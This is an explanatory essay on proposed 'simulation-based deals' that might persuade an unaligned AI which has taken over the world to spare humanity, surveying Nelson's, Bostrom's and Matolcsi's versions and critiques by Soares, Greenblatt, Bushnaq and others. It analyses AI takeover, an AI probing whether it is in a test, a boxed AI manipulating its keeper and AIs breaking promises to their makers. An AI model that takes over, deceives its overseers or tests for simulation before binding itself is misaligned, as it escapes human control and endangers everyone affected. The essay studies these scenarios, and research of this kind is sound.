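# Whether simulation-based deals with unaligned AI deserve effort in AI safety strategy

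## What is a simulation-based deal, and what would it mean to work on one?

A simulation-based deal is a proposed bargain between humanity and an artificial intelligence that has escaped human control. The proposal comes out of AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems with the goals their makers intended. If that fails, an unaligned AI, one with other goals, could become capable enough to gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, which writers on the subject call takeover. After takeover, nobody could compel the AI to do anything, and if it wanted Earth's matter for its own projects, it might kill everyone by using it. People who favour the deal hope to give such an AI a reason, based on its own goals, to leave humans alive.

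Suppose an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible (the field's stock example of a goal that is neither kind nor cruel) has just taken over. It could turn Earth into paperclips. But it has read that some humans planned, if they succeeded at alignment, to build convincing simulations of worlds like this one and reward AIs that spared people after taking over. The AI may therefore be in base reality, meaning the physical world rather than a simulation, or in a test run by a surviving civilisation that aligned its AI and now has the resources of many star systems. It can't tell the two apart from the inside. David Matolcsi's 2024 essay *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, which revived the proposal, gives an illustrative example in which an AI that spares people gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a test.

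Let q be the AI's probability that it is in such a test. If it spares Earth, it gains 10q planets in expectation and gives up 1 − q, so sparing Earth is the better choice whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. This assumes an AI that values every planet equally, believes the offer, and expects nothing if it refuses. Much of the dispute is about assumptions like these.

### The concepts

Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about which of several identical-seeming situations in the world is one's own. In a 2004 example from the philosopher Adam Elga, Dr. Evil learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him, in surroundings that look just like his, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil can't tell whether he is the original. If there were nine duplicates instead of one, a natural estimate of his chance of being the original would be one in ten.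 Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, though *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a blog post about using the same trick on AIs, records that he was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion.

The usual starting point for explaining why an AI might suspect it is in a simulation is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument. Bostrom (2003) observed that later generations with enormous computing power could run many detailed simulations of people like their ancestors. He argued that at least one of three things must then be true: almost no civilisations reach that level of computing power, almost none of those that reach it run such simulations, or people with experiences like ours are almost certainly simulated. The argument does not settle which, so a person can accept it and still deny being in a simulation, as Bostrom points out in *The Simulation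 Argument FAQ*. A promise to run simulations bears on the second possibility, because keeping it would make such simulations a little less rare.

The deal also depends on how an agent chooses. An agent following causal decision theory picks the act with the best causal effects, while one following updateless decision theory picks the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it is in. Suppose a traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading people will take her to town only if he expects her to withdraw money from an ATM there and pay him. Once she is in town, paying causes nothing she wants, so if she follows causal decision theory, she would keep the money. The driver foresees this and leaves her in the desert. If she follows updateless decision theory, she would pay, because that policy looked best from the desert, so she gets her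 ride. Logical decision theory and functional decision theory, which recur in the critics' writing, are closely related to updateless decision theory and give the same answer here.

Like the traveller at the ATM, a surviving civilisation is already safe, so rewarding a simulated AI cannot cause the civilisation's rescue. The AI's side of the deal is less demanding, because even an AI that follows the causal rule can accept the offer if it is unsure whether it is simulated. If it is simulated, its mercy causes the reward.

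Acausal trade is mutual benefit between parties who cannot interact, where each acts on a prediction of the other. Suppose a gardener in Oslo likes tulips wherever they grow, and one in Lisbon feels the same about roses. They never communicate, but each knows well how the other thinks. Each has a spare corner where her own favourite grows badly and the other's would thrive. Each plants the other's flower there because she predicts that the other will do so only if she does too. Matolcsi thinks his proposal is basically a trade of this kind, between worlds where humanity solves alignment and worlds where an AI takes over. He finds it easier to reason about simulations, but he keeps the language of trade as a reminder that people in the luckier worlds would have to give something up for the rescue.

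To add up gains and losses across worlds, we have to weight each world, and this weight is called its measure. In one interpretation of quantum physics, the world keeps splitting into branches, which can have different measures. Suppose one branch has measure 0.99 and the other 0.01. A bet that wins one dollar in the heavy branch and loses ten in the light one is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 dollars, so it is a good bet, though it would be a bad one if the branches counted equally. The same calculation can make a deal bad for an AI. If an AI in the heavy branch gives up one planet there in exchange for ten in the light branch, it loses 0.99 planets and gains only 0.1, weighted by measure. Matolcsi concedes in a footnote that in infinite universes, it is unclear whether one can simply count simulated worlds against real ones at all.

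Finally, an offer differs from a threat, which in the technical sense is a conditional promise to do something that harms both another agent and oneself, made only to change the other agent's behaviour. Dr. Evil faces a threat, while the AI in the paperclip example faces an offer, at least if the simulators leave it no worse off for refusing. The difference matters because several decision theorists expect a capable agent to ignore threats as a matter of policy, so that nobody gains by making them.

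### Where the idea came from

The earliest version Matolcsi could find was as much a threat as an offer. In 2007 Rolf Nelson posted a puzzle he called the AI Deterrence problem to SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI. In his scenario, a rogue AI gets loose in 2040. Its only goal is to work out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to do so. Nelson asked what anyone in 2007 could do about it.

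Nelson's answer was to make a public, credible promise. If the AI built in 2040 turned out to be friendly instead, he would later ask it to build a copy of the rogue one, give the copy the beliefs and observations the original would have had, and run it up to the moment of decision. If the copy tried to destroy mankind, he would shut it down. If it rewrote itself to be friendly, he would let it finish its calculation. A real rogue AI would have read about the promise on the internet and could not be sure that it was not the copy. Nelson chose a goal that an AI could complete, which made the reward easy to provide. Others in the discussion reframed his one-way deterrent as cooperation between friendly and rogue AIs, each simulating the other, which is much closer to the trade people argue about now.

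He also suggested leaving the details to the friendly AI. The blog that carries *Adam Elga on deterrence* turned this suggestion into an "Open Promise" to ask an AI, after a good outcome, which promise would have been the best one to make in 2007, and then to act as though that promise had been made. Keeping it should take no more than about 0.00001 of humanity's future resources, and having made it should improve humanity's prospects by at least that factor, for instance by cutting the risk of destruction from 50 per cent to just under 49.9995 per cent. The blogger presented the scheme as a possible "last line of defense". He granted that no human would be persuaded by the reasoning, and asked only whether an AI might be. His *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) gives a longer list of possible failures. Humans might not bother to run the simulations, or running them might turn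 out to be unethical. The AI might be unable to conceive of being simulated, or might treat the whole scheme as coercion.

Bostrom named the idea "anthropic capture" and brought it to a much larger audience in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the dangers of machines that far outthink people. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, describes it as a case where an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to behave as its simulators would reward. The guide lists it beside more familiar controls, such as confining the AI or setting tripwires. Bostrom's version didn't require anyone to promise the AI anything, because the AI's suspicion that it was in a simulation would be enough, even if no simulator existed.

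He also thought it might work on only some AIs. An AI that wants endless paperclips may behave as though its world is certainly real, because it can make very many of them only in a real world. An AI that would be content with forty-five virtual paperclips has no such reason to ignore the possibility that it is in a simulation, and its beliefs about what simulators reward could determine most of what it does. Later writers drew on both Nelson and Bostrom. *Message to Any Future AI*, for example, is addressed to an AI and uses what it calls Nelson's "attack" to argue that the AI reading it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence.

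In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about alignment, rejected the whole family of ideas, arguing that an AI with nothing to gain from humans has no decision-theoretic reason to give them anything. Matolcsi published his reply in September 2024. He said that the ingredients weren't new, but that nobody had written up the strongest version, in which a civilisation that solved alignment the ordinary way asks the AI for very little and rewards it generously. Soares argued with him at length in the comments and conceded part of the case, but still expected oblivion after an unaligned takeover. Essays on what might motivate an AI were still linking to Matolcsi's in February 2026.

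### What counts as effort

To ask whether such deals deserve effort is to ask about at least four activities, and they differ a good deal in cost.

One kind of work is studying the theory, which means paying people to work on self-locating uncertainty, decision theory and the conditions under which an AI would find an offer worth taking. An example is an unfinished draft on the blog that published *Adam Elga on deterrence*. It considers a version of AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a reward-seeking agent. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it seizes the world outright and 0.999 if it seizes the world but leaves people reasonable autonomy. If it is in a test, the hostile course earns nothing, so a probability of being tested above roughly 0.001 is enough to make the gentler course better. Five years later, *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* lists a problem with this example. An agent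 of this design has trouble acting sensibly in any world that contains a computer as powerful as itself, and a simulator would need one. Theoretical work like this takes researchers' time but doesn't commit anyone to anything.

One way to work on a deal is to pledge publicly to do something later, with nothing to enforce the pledge. Matolcsi did this in his essay, saying he would put a lot of his own resources into the simulations and the payments if he lives to see a good outcome, and he urged others to do the same. He explained that his main reason for writing was to leave evidence that a future AI could find. Writing a pledge takes an afternoon, and the only other downside is any credibility lost by the people who sign it, and perhaps by their field.

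A binding commitment dictates or strongly constrains what people do later, whatever they then want. In the discussion under Matolcsi's essay, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, advised against committing to the scheme. He would commit only to thinking the argument over carefully once humanity has survived the transition to advanced AI, partly because he found acausal trade potentially frightening. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that anyone today could bind their later selves even if they wanted to, and compared the attempt to a child vowing to spend his adult fortune on comic books. Dai also mentioned the possibility of building the relevant decision theory into an aligned AI so that it would keep the commitment, but he disliked that even more.

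The last activity is relying on the deal when setting strategy. For example, a laboratory might accept a riskier training run because it thought an escaped AI would probably spare people anyway, or a funder might move money away from preventing takeover for the same reason. A mistake here could lead to deaths. A milder form is to lower one's estimate of the chance of extinction because of the deal, without changing any plans.

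People combine these in different ways. Matolcsi pledges, and he thinks the argument counts strongly against anyone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 80 per cent, but he warns against complacency and wants people to keep working to prevent takeover in the normal way. Shlegeris would allow some study but decline to commit. Dai has worked on decision theory for years and thinks a commitment made now wouldn't bind anyone. Someone might also think the theory is too speculative to fund but still sign a pledge, because signing takes almost no effort.

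Sceptics hold that neither decision theory nor a promise about simulations will save anyone from an unaligned AI, because the AI will gain more from using Earth for its own ends than from anything survivors could offer. They add that talk of rescue may falsely reassure people while there is still time to prevent a takeover, and that effort should go to preventing one.

Supporters think a public pledge is worth making even if it only slightly raises the chance that an AI spares people, because it requires almost nothing now and would take a tiny share of a successful civilisation's resources later. They want it made before any takeover, while it can still become part of what a future AI knows about the people who built it.

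## How would the deal change what an AI does?

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* gives the most detailed version of the offer. Matolcsi imagines a future in which humanity has built an aligned superintelligence and spread through space until it meets advanced aliens or reaches the limit of how far it can ever travel. These survivors use a small fraction of their resources to run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that is just capable enough to take over its world and hasn't yet had time to build far more capable successors. If no computer simulation were good enough, the survivors could set aside real planets, let life evolve there under a shell of fake stars, and watch with tiny robots until somebody built an AI.

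### The terms

When an unaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the survivors watch its behaviour. To earn the reward, it first has to stabilise the world and make sure that nobody builds another dangerous AI, without otherwise harming people. Then it has to rewrite its own code so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, interfering only as needed to stop them from wiping themselves out. Changing its goals this reliably would be hard, since the AI would basically have to solve the alignment problem for itself. Matolcsi's deal gives it as long as it needs, and he thinks it would want to solve that problem anyway before building successors smarter than itself.

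The AI must bind itself in this way before it tries to find out whether it is in a simulation. Until then, it must not build a successor clever enough to see through the deception, run computations meant to strain the simulators' hardware, or start colonising space on a large scale, which would force the simulators to model a much bigger world. The proposal depends on this order because an AI that could check first would bind itself only in the simulations, and in base reality it would use the Earth. Under Matolcsi's rule, an AI that checks first in a simulation has already failed the test, and an AI in base reality can't tell that the rule doesn't apply to it. Once it has bound itself, it can expand into the rest of the universe. As time passes and no simulators appear, it will become more confident that its world is real, but by then it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

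If the AI complies, the survivors' own AIs check that the binding will hold. The survivors then reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe, to use as it likes so long as it doesn't torture sentient beings. The figure of 10 is made up, as Matolcsi admits, but he sketched a scale of payments that he would use if he were running the simulations himself:

| What the AI does | What it gets |
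| --- | --- |
| Leaves people alone and binds itself to go on doing so | 10 planets, less a deduction in proportion to the number of people it killed while taking over |
| Also improves life on Earth in ways the survivors approve of and the inhabitants don't really mind | Another 10 planets |
| Permanently leaves only some human population alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone physically but runs their uploaded minds in a virtual world | 2 planets, if the uploads have experiences like those of the people they copy |
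| Harms people without need, or tests for a simulation first | At best, a server to run on |

The survivors would stop an AI that refuses the deal, but they wouldn't punish it. Matolcsi thinks they would have obligations to a mind they had created, even an uncooperative one. He also wants the AI to be better off for having existed, so that it has no reason to treat the offer as a threat. To avoid rewarding AIs for seizing power, he adds a rule for a simulated AI that could have schemed against its makers but chose to let them align it. The survivors would save a copy from before its goals changed and revive it outside the simulation. They would reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then handed power to an aligned successor.

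### When a causal reasoner accepts

As in the paperclip example, an AI that follows causal decision theory would take the deal if 10q > 1 − q, where q is its probability of being in one of the survivors' simulations. This means q must be above 1/11, assuming for now that the only alternative is base reality. In general, if the AI must give up c planets and the reward is r planets, q must be above c/(c + r). If the survivors offered 100 planets instead of 10, a probability of about 1 per cent would be enough.

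The survivors can also raise q by running more simulations. Suppose that civilisations like ours succeed at alignment in worlds with measure p and lose control in worlds with measure 1 − p, and that each successful one runs s simulations. An AI that counts all the situations it could be in, weighted by measure, will put the odds of being in a simulation at ps to 1 − p. This assumes that worlds of both kinds exist, or that the AI reasons as though they did. If half of civilisations succeed and each runs two simulations, the odds are 2 to 1, so q is 2/3. If only 1 per cent succeed, they need ten simulations each to push q just over 1/11, and if one in a million succeed, they need about 100,000. Matolcsi would therefore let the survivors decide how many simulations to run, and they would run more if they concluded that they had been very lucky.

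One commenter objected that there are far too many possible AIs to simulate. If picking out one unaligned AI from all those people might build takes 100 bits, covering them all would take 2^100 simulations, or about 10^30. But the simulated AIs don't have to match the real one. Suppose only two AIs exist. One wants paperclips and lives in base reality, the other wants corkscrews and lives in a simulation, and neither can tell which of them is simulated. Each has the same reason to give up a planet, even though nobody simulated the one that wants paperclips. Soares at first argued that a real AI could be confident it was real, because the survivors would have so many possible AIs to choose from that they were very unlikely to simulate any given one. He withdrew that argument after a long private discussion with Matolcsi.

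Some AIs might only want to survive, or to finish some large but limited task. Such an AI would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth alone, and Matolcsi thinks the survivors could ask it for much more, such as handing power to a successor that is aligned with humans but also protects the old AI. In the simulations, an AI that did this would be certain to survive, one that merely spared people would have a 50 per cent chance, and one that harmed them would have at most a 25 per cent chance. Suppose that in base reality, handing over power carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction and keeping it carries none. If q is the probability that the AI is in a simulation, handing over power gives it a better chance of survival than merely sparing people when 0.5q > 0.01(1 − q), or when q is above about 2 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that anybody with enough computing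 power could make similar demands of such an AI, so humanity's descendants would be competing with every other simulator for its obedience. Matolcsi agreed that this made the larger bargain less likely to work.

### When an updateless reasoner accepts

An updateless AI picks one policy for every world in which an AI like it might face this choice. Suppose that in the worlds where alignment succeeds, with measure p, the survivors spend a total of R planets on the AI's goals if they find that it would spare people. In the other worlds, with measure 1 − p, the same policy costs the AI C planets. Sparing people is then the better policy if

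pR > (1 − p)C.

If p is 1 per cent and Earth is the only planet at stake, the survivors have to give the AI more than 99 planets. The AI could spare people even if it were certain that its world is real, just as the traveller pays at the ATM when she is already safe in town.

This condition doesn't depend on the number of simulations. The survivors could run a million simulations and give the AI 10 planets in each, or run one and give it 10 million. They could also run none, predict what the AI would do in some other way, and use 10 million planets for whatever it wants. R is 10 million in all three cases, and because the AI adds up planets over all the worlds its policy affects, it has no reason to care how the survivors divide them.

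Soares made this point with an extreme case. Suppose humanity survives in one branch in a billion, and the survivors there simulate the AI a trillion times. Counting copies, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the AI is in a simulation. Suppose also that the survivors have only 100 million planets to offer, so each copy can expect a ten-thousandth of a planet. Weighted by the survivors' one-in-a-billion share of branches, the whole offer is worth a tenth of a planet, while sparing Earth means giving up almost a full one. The AI should refuse, even though it is nearly certain to be in a simulation.

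Soares first took the proposal to be a request for the whole universe, which humanity could not compensate the AI for if it survived in so small a share of reality. Greenblatt corrected him with an example. In it, the AI holds one universe and the survivors hold another of equal measure. The AI gives up less than one part in 100 million of its universe to keep people alive and happy, and the survivors give it one part in a million of theirs, so it ends up with slightly more than one universe in total. Soares then agreed that if humanity survives in 1/X of reality and offers 1/Y of its universe, the AI gains from the deal as long as 1/(X·Y) of a universe is more than it gives up by sparing people. When humanity rarely survives, this is nearly the same as the condition above, since 1 − p is then close to 1. Whether the survivors could give enough to meet it is a separate question.

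If the odds of being in a simulation are ps to 1 − p, the causal condition, 10q > 1 − q, becomes 10s × p > 1 − p. Since 10s is the total that the survivors give across their simulations, this is the updateless condition with C set to one planet. A causal AI that values planets equally and counts its possible situations in this way will therefore make the same choice as an updateless one.

A causal AI will spare people only if simulations exist, or it thinks they do, because otherwise sparing them could not cause a reward. It also loses this reason to spare them once it learns that its world is real, so Matolcsi wants it to bind itself early. An updateless AI does not need to commit early. Shlegeris suggested that it could put off the decision until it was able to model the survivors well, and kill everyone then if no trade was on offer. It would not have to promise people a permanent share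 of the sunlight, but it would still have to keep them alive during its early growth. Greenblatt thought the AI would make most of its sacrifice in that period anyway.

### Do the simulations do any work?

In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares argued that any effect of the deal on an AI would come from the payment, not the simulations. An AI that cares about the world beyond its own senses wants as much of reality as possible to turn out the way it likes, and making extra copies of the AI doesn't change how much is possible. If an AI cares about its own experiences, added up over all its copies, the survivors could affect it by making more copies. But Soares thought a sane AI of this kind would see the scheme as a threat and ignore it. The simulations might still sway an AI with a convenient flaw in its reasoning, but he saw no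 reason to think that people could give an AI the right flaw more easily than they could align it.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, called simulating the AI millions of times "mostly a distraction" from a trade that could work without it. Greenblatt agreed with most of the essay but made a similar criticism. If the AI has a good decision theory and values resources roughly in proportion to their amount, he argued, the survivors only need to predict accurately whether it would spare people. He saw a moral advantage in prediction, since it might not require creating a sentient AI just to test it. He also thought an AI swayed by the number of simulations would be easy to exploit. Others would use the same trick to take everything it owned, and the survivors would then have to bargain with them instead.

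After talking with Matolcsi, Soares gave an example in which the hidden test is unnecessary. Suppose the survivors find a planet where aliens have built an unaligned AI. They could hide, wait to see whether the AI gives its makers one star, and give it two stars if it does. Or they could introduce themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and give the makers a second star. Each party ends up with the same number of stars either way, and in the second case nobody has to fool the AI. The AI only needs to expect such buyers, so that it keeps its makers, or copies of them, to sell.

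Matolcsi accepted that an AI that maximises expected value would be indifferent between a million rewards of 10 planets and one reward of 10 million. He wants the simulations for AIs that reason less well. If p is 1 per cent and each surviving civilisation runs a single simulation, the AI's chance of being in one is 1 per cent, however large the reward. With a million simulations each, the chance is 99.99 per cent. An AI that dismisses small probabilities would refuse the first offer and might accept the second, though the total reward is the same. Running the simulations would probably take few resources compared with the rewards, so dividing the total among many simulations would add little to the resources needed. Matolcsi thought the first AI to take over might use causal decision theory, as he believes many people do, and that his critics were far too confident it would use updateless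 decision theory. Habryka disagreed about people, citing the way they respond to threats. Matolcsi also thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that the survivors couldn't predict a complex AI without running some kind of simulation, in which case the two plans would be much the same.

The critics are right about the mathematics, and Matolcsi hardly disputes it. But his reason for keeping the simulations also holds up, because nobody knows yet how the AI will reason, and the precaution requires little. A difficulty that Greenblatt raised with his own preferred version also supports Matolcsi's case. The AI gives up the most by sparing people during and just after the takeover, when it may not yet be good at predicting what distant survivors would do. If the survivors know that its choice can't depend on theirs, they have no reason to reward it, and the trade fails. Greenblatt thought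 solving this might require a binding commitment. An AI that suspects it is in a simulation has the easier problem of guessing what its simulators would reward, which Matolcsi compares to predicting which answers people will approve of during training. The mathematics can't settle whether the AIs that people actually build would reason in either way.

Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems about the feasibility of acausal trade, has a more general objection to making simulation central. In the usual story, civilisations A and B each decide what to do by simulating the other, so A has to simulate B simulating A, and so on without end. Critch would instead have each side write out an argument about the other, which takes far less computation and can finish.

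The mathematical basis for this is Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that both sides keep the bargain, and suppose they are set up so that x is true if they can prove the statement "if x is provable, then x is true". If x is provable, then the quoted statement is provable too, because it follows trivially from x, and the setup then makes x true. This argument proves the quoted statement from the setup alone, so both sides keep the bargain without either having to simulate the other.

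Critch also argues that trading with one partner at a time is inefficient, and that a civilisation would do better to work out which norms many others would endorse. He strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey such norms, so he doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety.

His objection applies to capable civilisations that use simulations to negotiate with each other. Matolcsi's deal avoids the endless nesting because only the survivors run simulations. They watch what the AI does, and the AI guesses what they want. Proofs might serve the survivors better if they were dealing with a mature superintelligence, but it is much less clear that an AI that had just taken over could write a proof about people it had never met.

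### Counter-simulations

The AI safety researcher Lucius Bushnaq objected under Matolcsi's essay that an AI that had wiped out humanity could also run simulations of societies about to build AI. Its younger self would then have less reason to think that any simulators were human. These simulations could be short and crude, as long as they fooled a young AI. Suppose humanity had only a small chance p of winning, and that each surviving civilisation runs s simulations, giving them a total weight of ps. To keep its younger self's probability of being in a human simulation at or below p′, the victorious AI has to run about sp/p′ simulations of its own. If p is 1 per cent, s is a million and p′ is 0.1 per cent, that comes to 10 million. The AI could easily run that many, because it controls nearly all the resources that the two sides have between them.

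Bushnaq concluded that the survivors would have to give up resources on the order of c/p to win this contest, where c is what the AI gives up by preserving humanity. For small p, this is again the updateless condition. He doubted that the contest would take place, because a sensible paperclip maximiser would consider only its chance of winning and how many extra paperclips the survivors would provide.

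Matolcsi answered that the AI would need far more resources to reward the young AIs that cooperated and to outbid humanity than to run the simulations. A worked example supports him. Suppose a young AI thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of being in a human test, a 1 per cent chance of being in base reality, and a 98 per cent chance of being in a simulation run by a victorious AI that offers no reward. In the last case, sparing a simulated Earth neither gains nor loses it any real paperclips, so that case doesn't affect its choice. In expectation, sparing Earth still gains it 0.1 planets and loses it 0.01.

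A victorious paperclip maximiser also couldn't fix this by rewarding its younger self with planets. It would have turned those planets into paperclips anyway, so the younger AI would gain nothing. An AI with different goals could offer a real reward, but it would have to want Earth destroyed more than humanity's descendants want it spared. Matolcsi says that he and many others would give up a galaxy for Earth, and he expects few others making offers to care about it nearly as much.

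Counter-simulations are more of a problem with the AIs that Matolcsi added the extra simulations for. These AIs consider only whether they are probably in a human test, and the victorious AI has far more resources than the human simulators, so its counter-simulations could outnumber their tests. Matolcsi answers that such an AI might think of human simulators first, so humanity could get its concession before anyone else made an offer. That is possible, but it depends on a guess about the order in which the AI considers possible simulators.

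An AI that only wants to survive is another hard case, because if it took over, it could promise survival to every simulated copy of itself. Matolcsi says he doesn't know whether such an AI would prefer this to handing over power. He still expects it to spare people, since it would give up very little by doing so and would improve its chances of survival if its simulators are human.

Bushnaq argued more broadly that simulations can't improve humanity's bargaining position. He compared it to a fight over a pie that Alice would win with probability 1 − p. If Alice and Bob settle instead, Alice gets almost all of the pie and Bob gets a slice roughly in proportion to p, whether or not Bob plans to simulate Alice in the worlds where he wins. Bushnaq didn't know whether a slice of that size would keep humanity alive for a billion years, a year or an hour. Greenblatt accepted that the share would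 be proportional to p, but guessed that one part in 100 million of all the resources at stake should be enough to keep an AI from killing people.

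## Why do critics say decision theory will not save us?

Soares wrote his 2022 essay because he kept hearing that a powerful AI with a good decision theory would leave humanity a few stars, even if all it wanted was paperclips. People who say this tend to assume that agents following logical decision theory are friendly to one another. Soares thinks they have misunderstood the theory, and he makes his case in a dialogue with an imaginary optimist who proposes a series of bargains. Most of these bargains ask for half of the reachable universe, far more than the single planet Matolcsi asks for. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* contains a point-by-point reply, which works much better against some of Soares's premises than others.

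### Cooperation has to pay

In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, a player can take box A alone or take both boxes A and B. Box B holds $1,000. Box A holds $1 million if a predictor expected the player to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. An agent following logical decision theory takes only box A, because players who do so usually find the million. The predictor doesn't have to be very good. If she is right with probability p, box A alone is worth $1,000,000 × p on average and both boxes are worth $1,000,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000, so taking only box A is better whenever p is above 50.05 per cent.

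Soares changes one detail so that a character called Omicron fills both boxes regardless of what the player will do. The same agent now takes both boxes, because their contents no longer depend on its choice and it never valued taking one box for its own sake.

Soares makes the same point with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, but both do better if neither informs than if both do. The agent stays silent only if its partner's silence depends on its own, so it would inform on a partner that was just a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. He thinks people who release an AI without knowing how it will treat them are probably in the position of the rock.

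Soares allows an exception. Suppose a tenth of the partners an agent might face are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that cooperate with both them and rocks. The agent should then cooperate with rocks too. Soares doubts that the real world is like this, once we weight each partner by how much it has to offer. But the exception is close to what Matolcsi proposes. Like the rocks, people whose world has been taken over can do nothing for the AI, but people whose world survived reward it according to how it treats them. Matolcsi agrees that an AI will spare people only if it gets more of what it wants that way. His deal therefore has to meet that condition, but the premise doesn't settle whether it can.

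### Checking that the AI will keep its word

Soares next imagines a person who has a paperclip maximiser locked in a box and offers to release it in exchange for half the universe. He sets aside his expectation that a real AI would simply manipulate her. She studies its code, decides there is a 50 per cent chance that it would keep the deal, and lets it out, since a quarter of the universe in expectation sounds better than whatever the next laboratory's AI would give her. But an AI that plans to betray her gets out on the same terms as an honest one and ends up with twice as many paperclips. It has a reason to be honest only if her decision depends on what it will actually do much later, when it is far more intelligent than she is.

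Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, return to this problem in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that supplements their book. They compare the AI to a used-car salesman. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. A buyer who can't tell the difference should pay only if the car is more than 80 per cent likely to work. If the salesman can see that she can't tell, he will bring out a broken car and save the working ones for mechanics.

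Agents that can read each other's minds don't have this problem. Researchers at the institute wrote a program called FairBot, which cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. They proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if written in different programming languages. Humans can't examine an AI this way. If they could, Soares argues, they would understand minds well enough to build an aligned AI and wouldn't need the bargain. They could also store the paperclip maximiser on a disk until it wrote them a new AI, one they could see would use 99.9 per cent of the universe for human ends and the rest for paperclips. If it refused, they could try another AI.

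Asking for less doesn't help the person with the box very much. A star system is about one part in 10^24 of the reachable universe, so even a tiny chance that her decision depended on the AI's honesty could be a reason for the AI to hand one over. Soares thinks a superintelligence could rule this out with enough confidence to keep the star system. That would take about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide, which the AI might get by scanning her brain or by noticing that she never looked at the relevant part of its code.

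Matolcsi's deal avoids most of this by having someone else do the checking. The people facing takeover don't release anything in exchange for a promise, because they have already lost control. The checking is done by a civilisation that succeeded at alignment by ordinary means. With the help of its own AIs, it can watch what the simulated AI does. Soares is right that anyone able to check such a deal could build an aligned AI. This civilisation has already built one, and it is bargaining on behalf of people in other worlds who couldn't.

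But part of the objection still applies. If Anyone Builds It warns that a young AI may sincerely make a promise that the superintelligence it grows into doesn't feel bound by, much as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. Matolcsi's proposal requires a young AI to bind its later self, and in base reality nobody will be there to check whether it has succeeded. The AI would probably want to learn how to do this anyway, for the sake of its successors, but it might still get the commitment wrong.

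Soares also worries that people would have to specify what the AI is promising. Even if they wanted only diamonds, he says, they would have to define a diamond precisely in the AI's own concepts, and a good future is much harder to define. So he thinks bargaining for half the universe would require people to solve the problem of specifying what they want, which is a large part of alignment. Matolcsi replies that he isn't asking for the best possible future. He wants the AI to leave people alive and free, and it only has to guess roughly what the simulators would approve of. This smaller request makes the problem easier, though awkward cases remain, such as whether an AI has spared people if it kills them and runs their uploaded minds. Matolcsi's scale of rewards settles some of these cases in advance.

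### Why would simulators reward mercy?

Soares sees no reason to expect that simulators would reward a kind AI with resources outside the simulation, as the optimist suggests. He grants that some copies of our world are probably simulated, though he expects them to be a small share of the total. But the simulators might prefer an AI that was very good at achieving its own goals, or one that filled its universe with corkscrews. He suspects that people imagine merciful simulators because they want things to turn out well.

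Matolcsi considers this the closest the essay comes to an argument against his proposal, and complains that Soares drops it after a few lines. He thinks a young AI would ask who might want to simulate Earth just before humans build superintelligence. An obvious answer is whoever from Earth went on to control the universe, which could be humanity's aligned descendants or an unaligned AI. Matolcsi expects the humans to be at least as interested in that period as the AI would be. If so, the chance that such a simulator is friendly to humans is at least as high as the chance that humanity ended up in control.

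The deal can work even if most simulators are unfriendly. Suppose the AI thinks it is equally likely to be in base reality or in a simulation of this kind, and that humanity had a one in ten chance of winning. It then gives a 5 per cent probability to being in a friendly simulation. With a reward of 10 planets, the AI expects to gain 0.5 planets and lose 0.5 by sparing Earth, so it is indifferent. With a reward of 20 planets, it should spare Earth.

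A broader version of the objection is that there are too many possible simulators with too many different goals. Matolcsi lists this among the ways his plan could fail. The AI might think of so many reasons for simulating Earth that it gives up trying to please anyone and does what it originally wanted. Or it might try to please the most likely simulator, who might not care about humans. He thinks this is possible but unlikely, because he doubts that many other hypotheses are as plausible as a simulation run by a successful humanity.

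In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, a commenter called TsviBT applied the argument to people. Matolcsi had written that he is probably in a simulation, but that this shouldn't change how he acts, because humans have no clear idea of what their simulators want. TsviBT replied that Matolcsi should then avoid offending the god of crows. In some other history, the descendants of crows might have built an AI aligned with them and taken over their universe. They could now be running simulations in which primates came out on top, and rewarding the primates that treat crows well. If an AI should spare humans because of what humanity's descendants might do, people should start being nicer to crows now for the same reason.

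Shlegeris thought that people could consider the crows' wishes later, when they were also deciding whether to build Matolcsi's simulations. TsviBT objected that people should consider those wishes as soon as they could make an agreement with their simulators. Greenblatt pointed out that Matolcsi wants AIs to spare people before they can run powerful simulations of their own.

Matolcsi agreed that the argument gives people a little extra reason to treat animals well, but he thought the case was weaker for animals than for AI. He doubts that a civilisation descended from crows would care much about its less intelligent relatives, since people don't care much more about baboons than about hippos. Humanity's descendants, by contrast, may include people who lived through the arrival of advanced AI and remember fearing it would kill their families. Some of them said beforehand that they wanted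 to run these simulations, whereas he pointed out that no crow ever planned to reward kind primates during a war between crows and primates 50 million years ago.

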